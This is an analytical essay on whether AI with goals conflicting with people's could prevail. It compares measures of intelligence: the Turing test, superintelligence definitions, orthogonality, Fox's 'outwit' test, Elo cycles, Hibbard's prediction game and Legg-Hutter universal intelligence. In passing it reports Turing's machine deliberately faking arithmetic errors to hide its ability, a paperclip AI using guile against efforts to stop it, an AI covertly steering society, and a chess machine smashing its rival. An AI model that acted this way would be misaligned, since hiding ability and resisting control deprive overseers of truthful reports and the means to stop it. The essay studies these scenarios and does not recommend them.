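# Whether AI with conflicting goals could outperform people, and how to compare the intelligence of very different minds

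## What it means for a machine to outperform people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can have goals that conflict with people's. Which side then achieves its goals depends on what each can do. Their abilities are hard to compare because psychologists designed the familiar measures of intelligence, such as IQ tests, for humans. Since 1950, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed other measures, some of them meant for any mind.

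Suppose a collector will pay up to $500 for an old map in an online auction, and a dealer has set a program to bid for the same map. Only one of them can have it. The program's ability to win depends on how well it times its bids and estimates the collector's limit. That ability is separate from whether the program would try to win, which the dealer settled by switching it on. The result also depends on what each side starts with. If the dealer has given the program $50,000 to spend, it will win however badly it bids, so winning is almost no evidence of its intelligence.

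The subject here is ability and starting resources. Whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with people's is a separate question with its own large literature.

An *agent* is anything that receives information and acts, and whose behaviour we can treat as the pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and gets information from, including other agents, so the collector and the bidding program are each part of the other's environment. Saying that a program has a goal need not imply anything about its inner life. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* uses a thin notion of a goal, on which saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. The bidding program "wants" the map in the sense that it reliably acts in ways that tend to get the map.

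A *preference ordering* ranks possible outcomes from worst to best by an agent's own goals. The collector ranks paying $900 for the map lowest, followed by going without it, getting it for $450, and getting it for $200. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) similarly defines values as systematic preferences that show up in what someone consistently chooses. Two agents have a *goal conflict* when one gets more of what it wants only if the other gets less. The collector and the dealer have a goal conflict over the map, but not over everything, since both would be worse off if the auction site crashed.

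### Judging by likeness

The best-known way of comparing machines with people involves no such conflict. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing, and replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers usually run today, the interrogator has to say which of two partners is the human.

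In Turing's imitation game, answers are typed so that looks and voices don't affect the judgment. Turing did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. That is reasonable if the question is about thinking, but in a conflict a physical advantage such as speed may alone decide who wins.

The game also gives a machine a reason to hide what it does well. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer given, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is wrong by 100. He explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very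 strong, and replied only that it doesn't matter if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence about a machine's ability, though passing may be evidence that it has some.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have since passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators talk to a person and a model at once and pick the human, so guessing would give the model 50%. According to the summary in *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, in 73% of games when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Without that instruction, it still did about as well as the real people in games with participants recruited online, but not in games with undergraduates. The model's knowledge and skill were the same in both conditions and only the instruction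 differed, which is strong evidence that the test measures likeness to people.

Even the likeness result depends on the format. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reviews a repeat with 15-minute games, in which some models still passed but by a narrower margin, and another team's attempt that came out the other way. In a far larger two-party version, with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, people facing a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time, as *Who are you?* reports. (The 70% figure that people often attach to the test was Turing's forecast of how interrogators would do by about the year 2000. It was never a pass mark.)

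### Judging by results

A second tradition judges a machine by what it can do, regardless of whether it could be mistaken for a person. The mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, gave an early and very demanding definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), calling a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

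The current term is *superintelligence*, and its standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on (a computer, a network, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. Most people now cite the wording in his 2014 book, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) quotes this wording alongside Good's, and the rest of this report uses the word in this sense.

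Turing also made predictions about thinking machines that had nothing to do with whether they could pass for human. In 1951 he wrote that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should at some stage expect them to take control, as quoted in Häggström (2021), *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

Results decide conflicts, so definitions of this kind fit the question better than the imitation game does. The fit is imperfect because they require superiority almost everywhere, while a contest usually depends on only a few abilities. The bidding program, for example, doesn't need general wisdom. Dung points out that an AI that isn't a superintelligence might still be able to overpower humanity if it were better than people in some strategically important fields.

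The definitions also leave out resources. A superintelligence with $10 loses an auction to a much less intelligent bidder with $500 if both can only bid. But it might earn the money first, or talk the collector out of wanting the map. Resources an agent gains along the way count towards its ability, so only those it *starts* with should be considered separately.

Someone has to decide which domains count as "virtually all domains of interest." Some researchers have tried to avoid that choice by defining intelligence mathematically. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures an agent's success across all computable environments, and Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how improbable an agent's results would have been without the agent. On a simpler view, the only thing that matters is whether the machine can outwit us.

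### Why ability and motive come apart

Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In both passages, the aim is separate from the machine's ability and has to be added.

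In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A good method of searching for plans stays good whatever the plans are for, so a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one island, or to making paperclips. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

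The claim that an AI with conflicting goals could outperform people is about what is possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals, including human welfare. This doesn't mean that hostile goals are likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes arguments about AI risk for treating the possibility of such goals as evidence that they are likely.

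The standing objection is that a really intelligent agent would think about its goals and drop the silly ones. Müller and Cannon's version turns on the meaning of "intelligence". When people argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, they picture a general intelligence like ours but greater. People can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count sand grains could wonder whether that was a good way to spend a life, and stop. A superintelligence that exceeds us in virtually every field could presumably do the same. Müller and Cannon think orthogonality looks plausible only for a narrower "instrumental" intelligence, which finds means to a given end and never questions the end.

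Häggström replies that an agent reflecting on whether to change its goal would judge the change by the goal it still has. If a paperclip maximizer considered switching to the preservation of ecosystems, it would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. Exceptions are possible but odd. For example, if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it met unless the maximizer rewrote its goal, the maximizer would rewrite it to protect the paperclips. Dung adds that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them.

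This reply works well for an agent with one fixed final goal that it knows it has. It is less convincing for agents with many vague goals, as people seem to have. Heylighen thinks the thesis fails for today's AI, because language models absorb human values along with knowledge from human text and need those values to judge what is relevant. That may be where their habits of judgement come from. But if, as Heylighen also holds, a language model takes its goals from the user's prompt, the same model can bargain for the dealer in the morning and for the collector in the afternoon, and be about as hard to beat both times.

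Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much of some reward as it can, supports the same conclusion. Dung notes that engineers can choose more or less any reward and get a system that is excellent at collecting it. Some game-playing programs have become skilled at going round in circles indefinitely, which served no purpose except to earn points. Dung leaves open whether one could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities on just any reward. Comparing abilities requires only the weaker point that how good an agent is at getting what it wants doesn't settle what it wants, so we have to find out the two separately.

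### Which people?

Whether a machine outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, published by Daily Nous, reports on a 2026 comment in *Nature* in which two philosophers, a computer scientist, and a linguist argue that generally intelligent AI already exists by reasonable standards. Their claim, even if correct, does not settle how such a system would perform against the best specialist in a field or against a large company.

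Good compared the machine with any individual, however clever. The people in imitation-game experiments have mostly been students and online volunteers. Bostrom's "best human brains" are also individuals, and he didn't count groups as superintelligences. He wrote that a company or the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but it isn't an intellect, and in many fields it does much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

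Whether a machine can outperform people depends a lot on speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, compares a person who stops someone from taking their chewing gum with a chain store that does the same. The store reacts just as fast because an employee is standing there, but the organisation adds no cleverness at that moment. It designed its procedures and incentives months or years earlier, and was probably much smarter at that than any one person. So a machine that can win within seconds may only ever face an individual, while one whose plan takes a year gives the whole organisation time to respond.

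Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare AI with individual people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that claims about AI surpassing it look weaker once we take this seriously. They are right that people seldom work alone. But AI systems needn't work alone either, since people can copy a program and run the copies as a team.

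*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which a machine first reaches rough parity with the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity, and eventually goes far beyond it. Between the first two points, perhaps for a long time, the machine would outperform any individual person but not humanity as a whole.

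In the auction, a program that beats the casual collector may do badly against a specialist, who recognizes that the map is a forgery and lets the program win it. The auction house can ban automated bidding, or a legislature can ban it everywhere. The collector can also get a bidding program, so that the original program faces a person with similar help. "All of humanity with its tools" includes every AI system that still does what people ask of it, which makes it a formidable opponent in theory. But humanity rarely acts as one agent, and its combined ability matters in a conflict only to the extent that people manage to use it together.

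## Fox's test: who prevails when goals conflict

In the auction, anyone can see who got the map without knowing whether the bidding program thinks like a collector. Joshua Fox, a writer on AI risk, turned this idea into a general test in *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong around 2012. Fox had earlier defined the worrying kind of AI as one that far outdoes people at everything, and now called that definition a useful shortcut. The essay rejects seven descriptions of such an AI because none picks out the right machines, and settles on an eighth, an AI that can outwit us when its goals are pitted against ours.

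### The descriptions Fox rejects

For most of the descriptions, Fox looks for a machine that fits the description but wouldn't matter much, or one that doesn't fit but would matter a great deal.

Human likeness is the natural place to start, because people are the main intelligence that we cooperate and compete with. If humanlike AI were the only kind that ever arrived, it would be like adding a few more people to the seven billion the world already had, which would only extend existing economic trends. The economist Robin Hanson has described emulated brains, which are human minds copied onto computers, and Fox expects them to have an extreme economic impact if they need fewer resources than people do. The emulations are equally humanlike whether or not they need fewer resources, so the difference in impact must come from their lower resource needs.

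A machine that is about to cure ageing, or to turn the solar system into computer hardware, matters to our future whether or not it is conscious. Even if certain abilities depend on consciousness, we would want to know whether the machine had those abilities, and we could test for them directly.

Being better than people in some areas is too weak a condition, since computers have long beaten us at arithmetic and chess without threatening anyone. Being better in all areas, as Good's definition requires, is too strong. Fox imagines a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking. It doesn't meet Good's definition, but it could still conquer the earth. One possible case is enough to refute the claim that a machine must be better in every area, so this is the most secure argument in the essay.

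A machine doesn't need to improve itself to be the kind of AI Fox has in mind, and self-improvement alone isn't enough. A program that could improve itself but stopped below human level would not qualify, while a machine that engineers built far above human level from the start would qualify even if it could never improve itself. Fox still thinks self-improvement is the most likely route to a dangerous machine.

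That leaves definitions of intelligence that don't refer to people. Legg and Hutter informally define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Fox finds too loose to identify the machines in question. Legg and Hutter's formal score, universal intelligence, is precise, but nobody can compute it. If people scored 3.1, for example, we could say we were worried about any AI at 3.1 or above, but we couldn't find out which ones those were. With a good approximation, we would only learn which machines are smarter by that measure.

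This last argument is weaker than the others because Fox's own test has a similar problem. We learn who outwits whom by watching the conflict, and by then it may be too late to act. Even a roughly accurate score would be useful if we had it beforehand.

### Trains, viruses and the word "outwit"

Some things already prevail over us without being intelligent. Fox gives the example of boarding an automated airport train and then realizing that it is going to Terminal 2 when you need Terminal 1. The train will achieve its "goal" and take you to Terminal 2 anyway. A virus likewise reproduces even though this harms the people it infects. Fox says that neither outwits us, because neither achieves complex goals in complex environments, as the definitions of intelligence require.

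So the word "outwit" brings back the notion of intelligence it was meant to replace, in the version that Fox had just found too loose. The explanation doesn't work very well for the virus either. A human body with an immune system is a complex environment by any standard, so only its simple goal could disqualify the virus. But Fox's main example of an AI that outwits us has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which is no more complicated than making as many copies of oneself as possible.

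We can better separate these cases by asking what happens when people resist. If the airport cuts the power, the train stops and has no other way to keep moving. The paperclip AI in the essay uses "trickiness and guile" to overcome our best efforts to stop it. The virus is somewhere in between. A single virus particle can't change its approach, but a large population mutates, and variants that escape a vaccine can spread. The virus can adapt this way only once the vaccine is in use, and only if a suitable mutation occurs. An agent that plans could anticipate the vaccine and interfere with the factory that makes it.

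On this reading, an agent outwits us to the extent that it keeps prevailing against the range of countermeasures we can devise, including ones it has never met. This definition does not depend on inner thought, and it places the train close to zero and the virus some way above it. We don't need to exclude the virus to judge danger, as Fox partly concedes. Fox writes that if a pandemic turned out to be the greatest threat to humanity, we should fight that, and perhaps move money from AI safety research to do it.

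People also have to notice a conflict before they can take countermeasures. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects that a future AI would defeat people "with brains rather than brawn", and that they might never find out what was causing their troubles. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, imagines a company whose electronic companions talk with everyone and are all connected to one central AI. The AI learns from these conversations how each person influences others and which ideas will spread. Its model of society is too complicated for any human to understand, so the chief executive gives up and tells it to maximize profits. An AI in that position could do people a lot of harm before anyone tried to stop it.

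### What likeness still matters for

If Fox is right, an opponent's psychological similarity to people is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. But the similarity matters morally. Fox calls human intelligence "our moral concern" and consciousness one of its central features. If an AI can suffer, people could wrong it by defeating it, which is not true of the airport train.

How much an AI resembles people may also affect how bad it would be to lose to it. One reader replied to the essay that emulated brains, and other AIs that learn our culture and values, would be part of mankind, and that it was ridiculous to group them with a runaway paperclip maximizer. On that view, a humanlike AI that won would be more like a successor than a conqueror. The reader was addressing what the winner would want, which is a separate question from who would win.

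Likeness does bear on ability in one way, because we find it easier to anticipate minds that resemble our own. We can guess what will tempt another person, or which trick will probably fool them. In an exchange in *All of JoshuaFox's Comments + Replies*, Fox was looking for evidence that language models have a fundamentally different cognitive architecture from ours. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo sketched a possible argument that they do. Language models have no bodily senses, take in far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, and learn by a different rule. Kokotajlo expected that if we could sort all current minds by how they think, people and language models would form separate groups. His sketch was not a study, but if it is correct, experience with human opponents is a poor guide to where these systems are weak.

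### Two goals in one world

A simpler version of the test avoids the word "outwit" altogether. It appears in the comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, a LessWrong post from about the same time in which Luke Muehlhauser asked for feedback on a paper written with Anna Salamon. Suppose that agent A has goal G, agent B has goal H, and the two goals are incompatible. Put both agents in the same world. If the world reliably ends up in state G, then A is the stronger. (The commenter's term was "optimization power", which Yudkowsky uses for a different measure.)

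This definition applies to any two agents, however different, so it also covers the virus. The commenter added that in a complex and uncertain world the winner would need broad abilities, since nobody could program all the right moves into it in advance. That seems right for a war or a market, but it is wrong for chess, where a program can win without being able to do anything else.

The definition also counts each side's starting resources, as the commenter recognized. Another participant in the thread therefore separated internal resources, such as a larger brain, from external ones, such as a larger bank account. Internal resources affect which actions an agent chooses, and external ones affect which actions are available to it. To compare intelligence, we would give both agents the same options.

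A third participant asked which kind of resource a pair of hands is. Losing them would make it harder to solve problems that have nothing to do with hands, because you couldn't take notes or type a program. In simple cases we can avoid this question by running the contest twice and swapping the starting positions, as chess players swap colours. The dealer's program and the collector could each bid once with $500 and once with $50,000. But nobody can swap a person's body for a data centre, so we can't fully separate the two kinds of resource when we compare people with machines.

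The definition also doesn't cover abilities that need no opponent. The commenter who proposed it pointed out that solving a given problem for five dollars may take a lot of intelligence even if nobody is trying to prevent it.

Like Fox's test, this one can be applied only after the contest. The commenter therefore hypothesized that we might be able to score agents so that one reliably beats another whenever its score is sufficiently higher. Nobody can stage a trial conflict between an AI and all of humanity, but if scores predicted winners, we could estimate the result from contests that we can stage.

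### Cycles

Another commenter based the objection on biology. An organism's fitness depends on its environment, which includes other organisms. Predation can be circular, with A defeating B, B defeating C and C defeating A. No set of scores can then rank every winner above the loser.

Suppose that program A beats program B, B beats program C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The Elo system, which is used to rate chess players, predicts that A will beat B with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is A's rating minus B's. A 70% chance corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so A should be 147 points above B, and B should be 147 above C. That would put A 294 points above C, and the system would predict that A beats C about 84% of the time, but A actually beats C only 30% of the time.

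The usual method chooses ratings that make each player's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Every program here has won 70 games against one opponent and 30 against the other, or 100 out of 200. The ratings are therefore equal and predict 50% for every pairing. Someone who remembered who usually beats whom would correctly predict 70% for the usual winner of each pairing.

This example shows that scores can't always predict winners. The commenter's hypothesis could still be true, because it concerned only large differences in score, and this example has none. To refute it, we would need a pair in which the lower-rated agent usually wins despite a large gap.

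Such a pair is easy to construct. Suppose A and C also play ten other programs, which are evenly matched with C and with one another. A beats each of the ten 95% of the time, but C beats A 70% of the time. If every pairing plays equally often, the fitted ratings put A about 330 points above C and predict that A will win about 87% of its games against C, when it actually wins 30%. A is by far the best player in the group, but C happens to play in a way that usually beats it. Real cycles have occurred among Go-playing programs.

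The same commenter suggested testing all agents on one standard set of environments. This always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on which set someone chooses. If the ten extra programs had been copies of C, A would have come last. Biologists have had a similar dispute about fitness. *Taming Fitness* argues that a single number does not fully summarize an organism's capacity to reproduce, and it opposes the widespread practice of averaging over different environments.

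*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes two measures of intelligence. An agent earns an absolute score by playing single-player games. The relative measure uses games with two or more players and can rank all the participants on a ladder. The paper calls the relative measure potentially richer but "not quite as objective". If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their order on the ladder may depend on who played most recently.

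### Hibbard's prediction game

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) uses a simple game to study whether computing power can settle a conflict. The two players, a predictor and an evader, are computer programs. In each round the evader chooses 0 or 1, and the predictor guesses which. Neither sees the other's current choice, but both remember all the earlier ones. The predictor wins the round if the guess is right, and otherwise the evader wins. Children play the same game with coins, under the name matching pennies.

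Hibbard says that a predictor *learns to predict* an evader if, from some round onwards, it guesses right every time. An evader *learns to evade* if, from some round onwards, the predictor guesses wrong every time. The two roles are equally hard, since a good predictor becomes a good evader by playing the opposite of its guess.

The main result applies to any computable limit on computation that grows from round to round, such as 2^*n* steps in round *n*. For each such limit, some predictor learns to predict every evader that stays within it, and some evader learns to evade every predictor that does.

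The proof describes how to build the predictor. In round 51, it lists all programs up to 50 bits long, of which there are about two quadrillion. It runs each one on the history of the game, within the limit, and crosses out any that would not have made the evader's actual moves. It then guesses whatever the first remaining program on the list would play next. The list gets longer every round, so it eventually includes the real evader, which is never crossed out. Only a finite number of programs come before the evader, and each either matches its moves forever or is crossed out after one wrong guess. After a finite number of mistakes, the predictor is therefore always right.

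Hibbard concludes that the game is an arms race in computing resources. The theorem supports this only for enormous computing advantages, because the predictor wins by simulating every possible opponent. By round 101 it has more than 10^30 programs to run. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations in its history. A limit of 2^*n* steps exceeds that after about 400 rounds, so no one could build this predictor. The theorem also doesn't show that the side with more computing wins in general, since a large computer can run a bad program.

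To study smaller advantages, Hibbard ran experiments with programs that record an opponent's habits in a lookup table. A program's table grew when the program won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually got all the table space and kept it. This happened partly because the rules gave winners more resources, which wouldn't be the case in some real conflicts. But when Hibbard made the programs choose at random more often, neither side could keep all the space. That suggests that larger tables did help, as long as there were habits to learn.

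A player that chooses truly at random wins half the rounds on average, no matter who it faces, so even a superintelligence couldn't expect to beat a fair coin at this game. But computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula, which an opponent with enough computing power could work out.

Knowing the opponent can matter more than computing power. Zhu and Kinzel point out in *Anti-Predictable Sequences* (1998) that for any prediction program there is another, no more complicated, that generates a sequence the first always gets wrong. The second program can do this without much more computing power by running a copy of the first and outputting the opposite of each prediction. People can keep and study a copy of an AI system, but no machine has a copy of a human opponent's brain, so people start with an advantage in this respect.

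Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) turned the game into a measure of intelligence. One version sorts evaders by size, the number of internal states they can be in. A predictor's score is the largest size up to which it learns to predict every evader, and a second number records how long this takes. All predictors face the same evaders, so cycles can't arise. But one weakness can determine the whole score. A predictor that beat every evader with up to a million states, except one with three states, would score 2. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) develops variations on Hibbard's measure, some of which classify predictors by rates of growth.

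Real conflicts differ from the game in several ways. A predictor in the game can lose the first billion rounds and still count as having learned to predict if it wins all the rest, but the loser of a war may not get another round. The game's players also can't talk, so they can't threaten each other or make a deal, and every round has a winner and a loser. By contrast, the collector and the dealer could agree to share the map.

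The players can also only choose 0 or 1. Hibbard's book describes a chess machine that calculates it may lose to another machine and decides to smash its opponent. People could likewise switch off a program they can't outplay. We therefore can't tell from a result under fixed rules who would win if either side could break them.

Hibbard thought the contest could be among people rather than between people and machines. In the 2008 paper, Hibbard wrote that financial markets, warfare and politics all include versions of the prediction game, and that AI threatens to hand control to a small group of people with the most computing power. Hibbard suggested that this arms race for computing power could explain the growth of income inequality since the start of the information economy, but offered no economic data.

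## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, tried to avoid choosing a standard set of test environments by including every environment a computer could simulate. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, adds up the reward an agent can expect in all of these environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

### From 70 definitions to one sentence

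IQ tests don't transfer well to machines. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is 100 by definition. Machines have no stable population to compare with, because one machine may be millions of times better than another, and next year's may be better still. The tests also assume that the test-taker wasn't built just to answer IQ questions. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), a study in Spanish, describes simple programs that the researchers Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to take IQ tests. The programs scored about as well as people.

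To find something more general, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. One psychologist called intelligence the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems. The same features kept coming up. An intelligent agent interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the definition that Fox found too loose, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

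The definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or planning, which Legg and Hutter treat as means to achieving goals. An agent that couldn't learn would do badly in many environments, so it would rate as less intelligent anyway. If an agent succeeded through some capacity that people don't have, that success would count in full.

### The formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because we can't explain a task in words to a dog, or to most programs, but we can reward them for doing it.

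One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change its guess.

The formula for universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

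π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule it uses to choose actions, given everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in it. Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

V lies between 0 and 1 because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. They did this to avoid having to choose how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0 per round. The first is far ahead after 100 rounds but behind after 1,000, so which is better depends on the weight given to later rewards. When the total is limited, that weighting is already part of each environment, because its rewards have to shrink or stop eventually.

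K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*, which we can think of as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, since a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and it halves with every extra bit. Bits here measure the length of a program, whereas in Yudkowsky's optimization power they measure how improbable an outcome was.

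There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1 to 4, and it gives 58 when *k* is 5. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Since simpler environments have more weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that bets on simple rules will do well on average.

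An intelligent agent won't do well every time. In another example from the paper, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player is saying yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Universal intelligence adds up results over so many environments that this kind of luck has very little effect on the score.

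An environment's simplicity is different from how easy it is. An environment could have extremely complicated rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would get a low weight because its rules need a long description, even though no agent could fail in it.

The formula measures only how well an agent performs, regardless of how it works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a giant table. John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Both meant to show that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if a lookup table succeeded in a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it did so. They argue that understanding matters in practice only if it affects performance,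 in which case the score will reflect it. That is the right attitude for judging a conflict, because losing to a system has the same consequences whether or not the system understands what it is doing.

The formula ranks some very simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. A program that records which actions brought rewards after which observations scores higher, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Looking ahead helps, for example, in an environment modeled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide back down for a reward 16 times as large.

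Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. The little program with the table of rewards therefore counts as more intelligent, although it would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would need reprogramming. A high score is evidence that an agent will do well when nobody knows in advance what a contest will involve, but it is poor evidence of how the agent will do in a contest with fixed rules.

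### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs on some reference machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On a second machine, the shortest programs for the same environments are 3, 1 and 2 bits long.

| Environment | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
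|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525, and B scores 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.4875. A is ahead, even though B does much better in two of the three environments. On the second machine, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.7125, so the ranking reverses even though only the language for describing the environments has changed.

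Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They replied that any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so changing machines changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. For a very long string, this change is negligible, since another 100 bits hardly matter when the complexity is a billion bits. But each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.

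### How far the reference machine can move the score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives each one a probability based on the weights above, works out all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent has the maximum score exactly when its actions are optimal under the weights, taken as initial beliefs about the world. The "most intelligent" agent is therefore the one that acts best given a particular set of initial beliefs, which come from the reference machine.

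Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly AIXI can act if its initial beliefs are bad. Suppose that on some reference machine, one of the shortest programs describes a world where everything proceeds as normal while the agent presses the left button, but all rewards stop forever the first time it presses anything else. An AIXI that starts with this belief will keep pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It therefore never finds out that pressing another button wouldn't stop the rewards.

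Leike and Hutter proved that they could build such a belief around any habit a program can follow. With a bad enough habit, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine comes as close as we like to the lowest possible score. In a game of predicting zeros and ones, for example, AIXI could get stuck with a habit that is right only a third of the time, while a player tossing a coin would be right half the time.

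We can also keep AIXI the same and change the machine used for scoring. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press left. We then pick a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where pressing left first means no reward ever, and any other first action means full reward forever. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that presses right first scores at least 0.999. Using similar methods, Leike and Hutter could bring any computable agent very close to the top score, including one that does nothing.

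These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should consider them unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to work out which machines were the most basic from how easily they can imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that we would then have to choose the standard machine.

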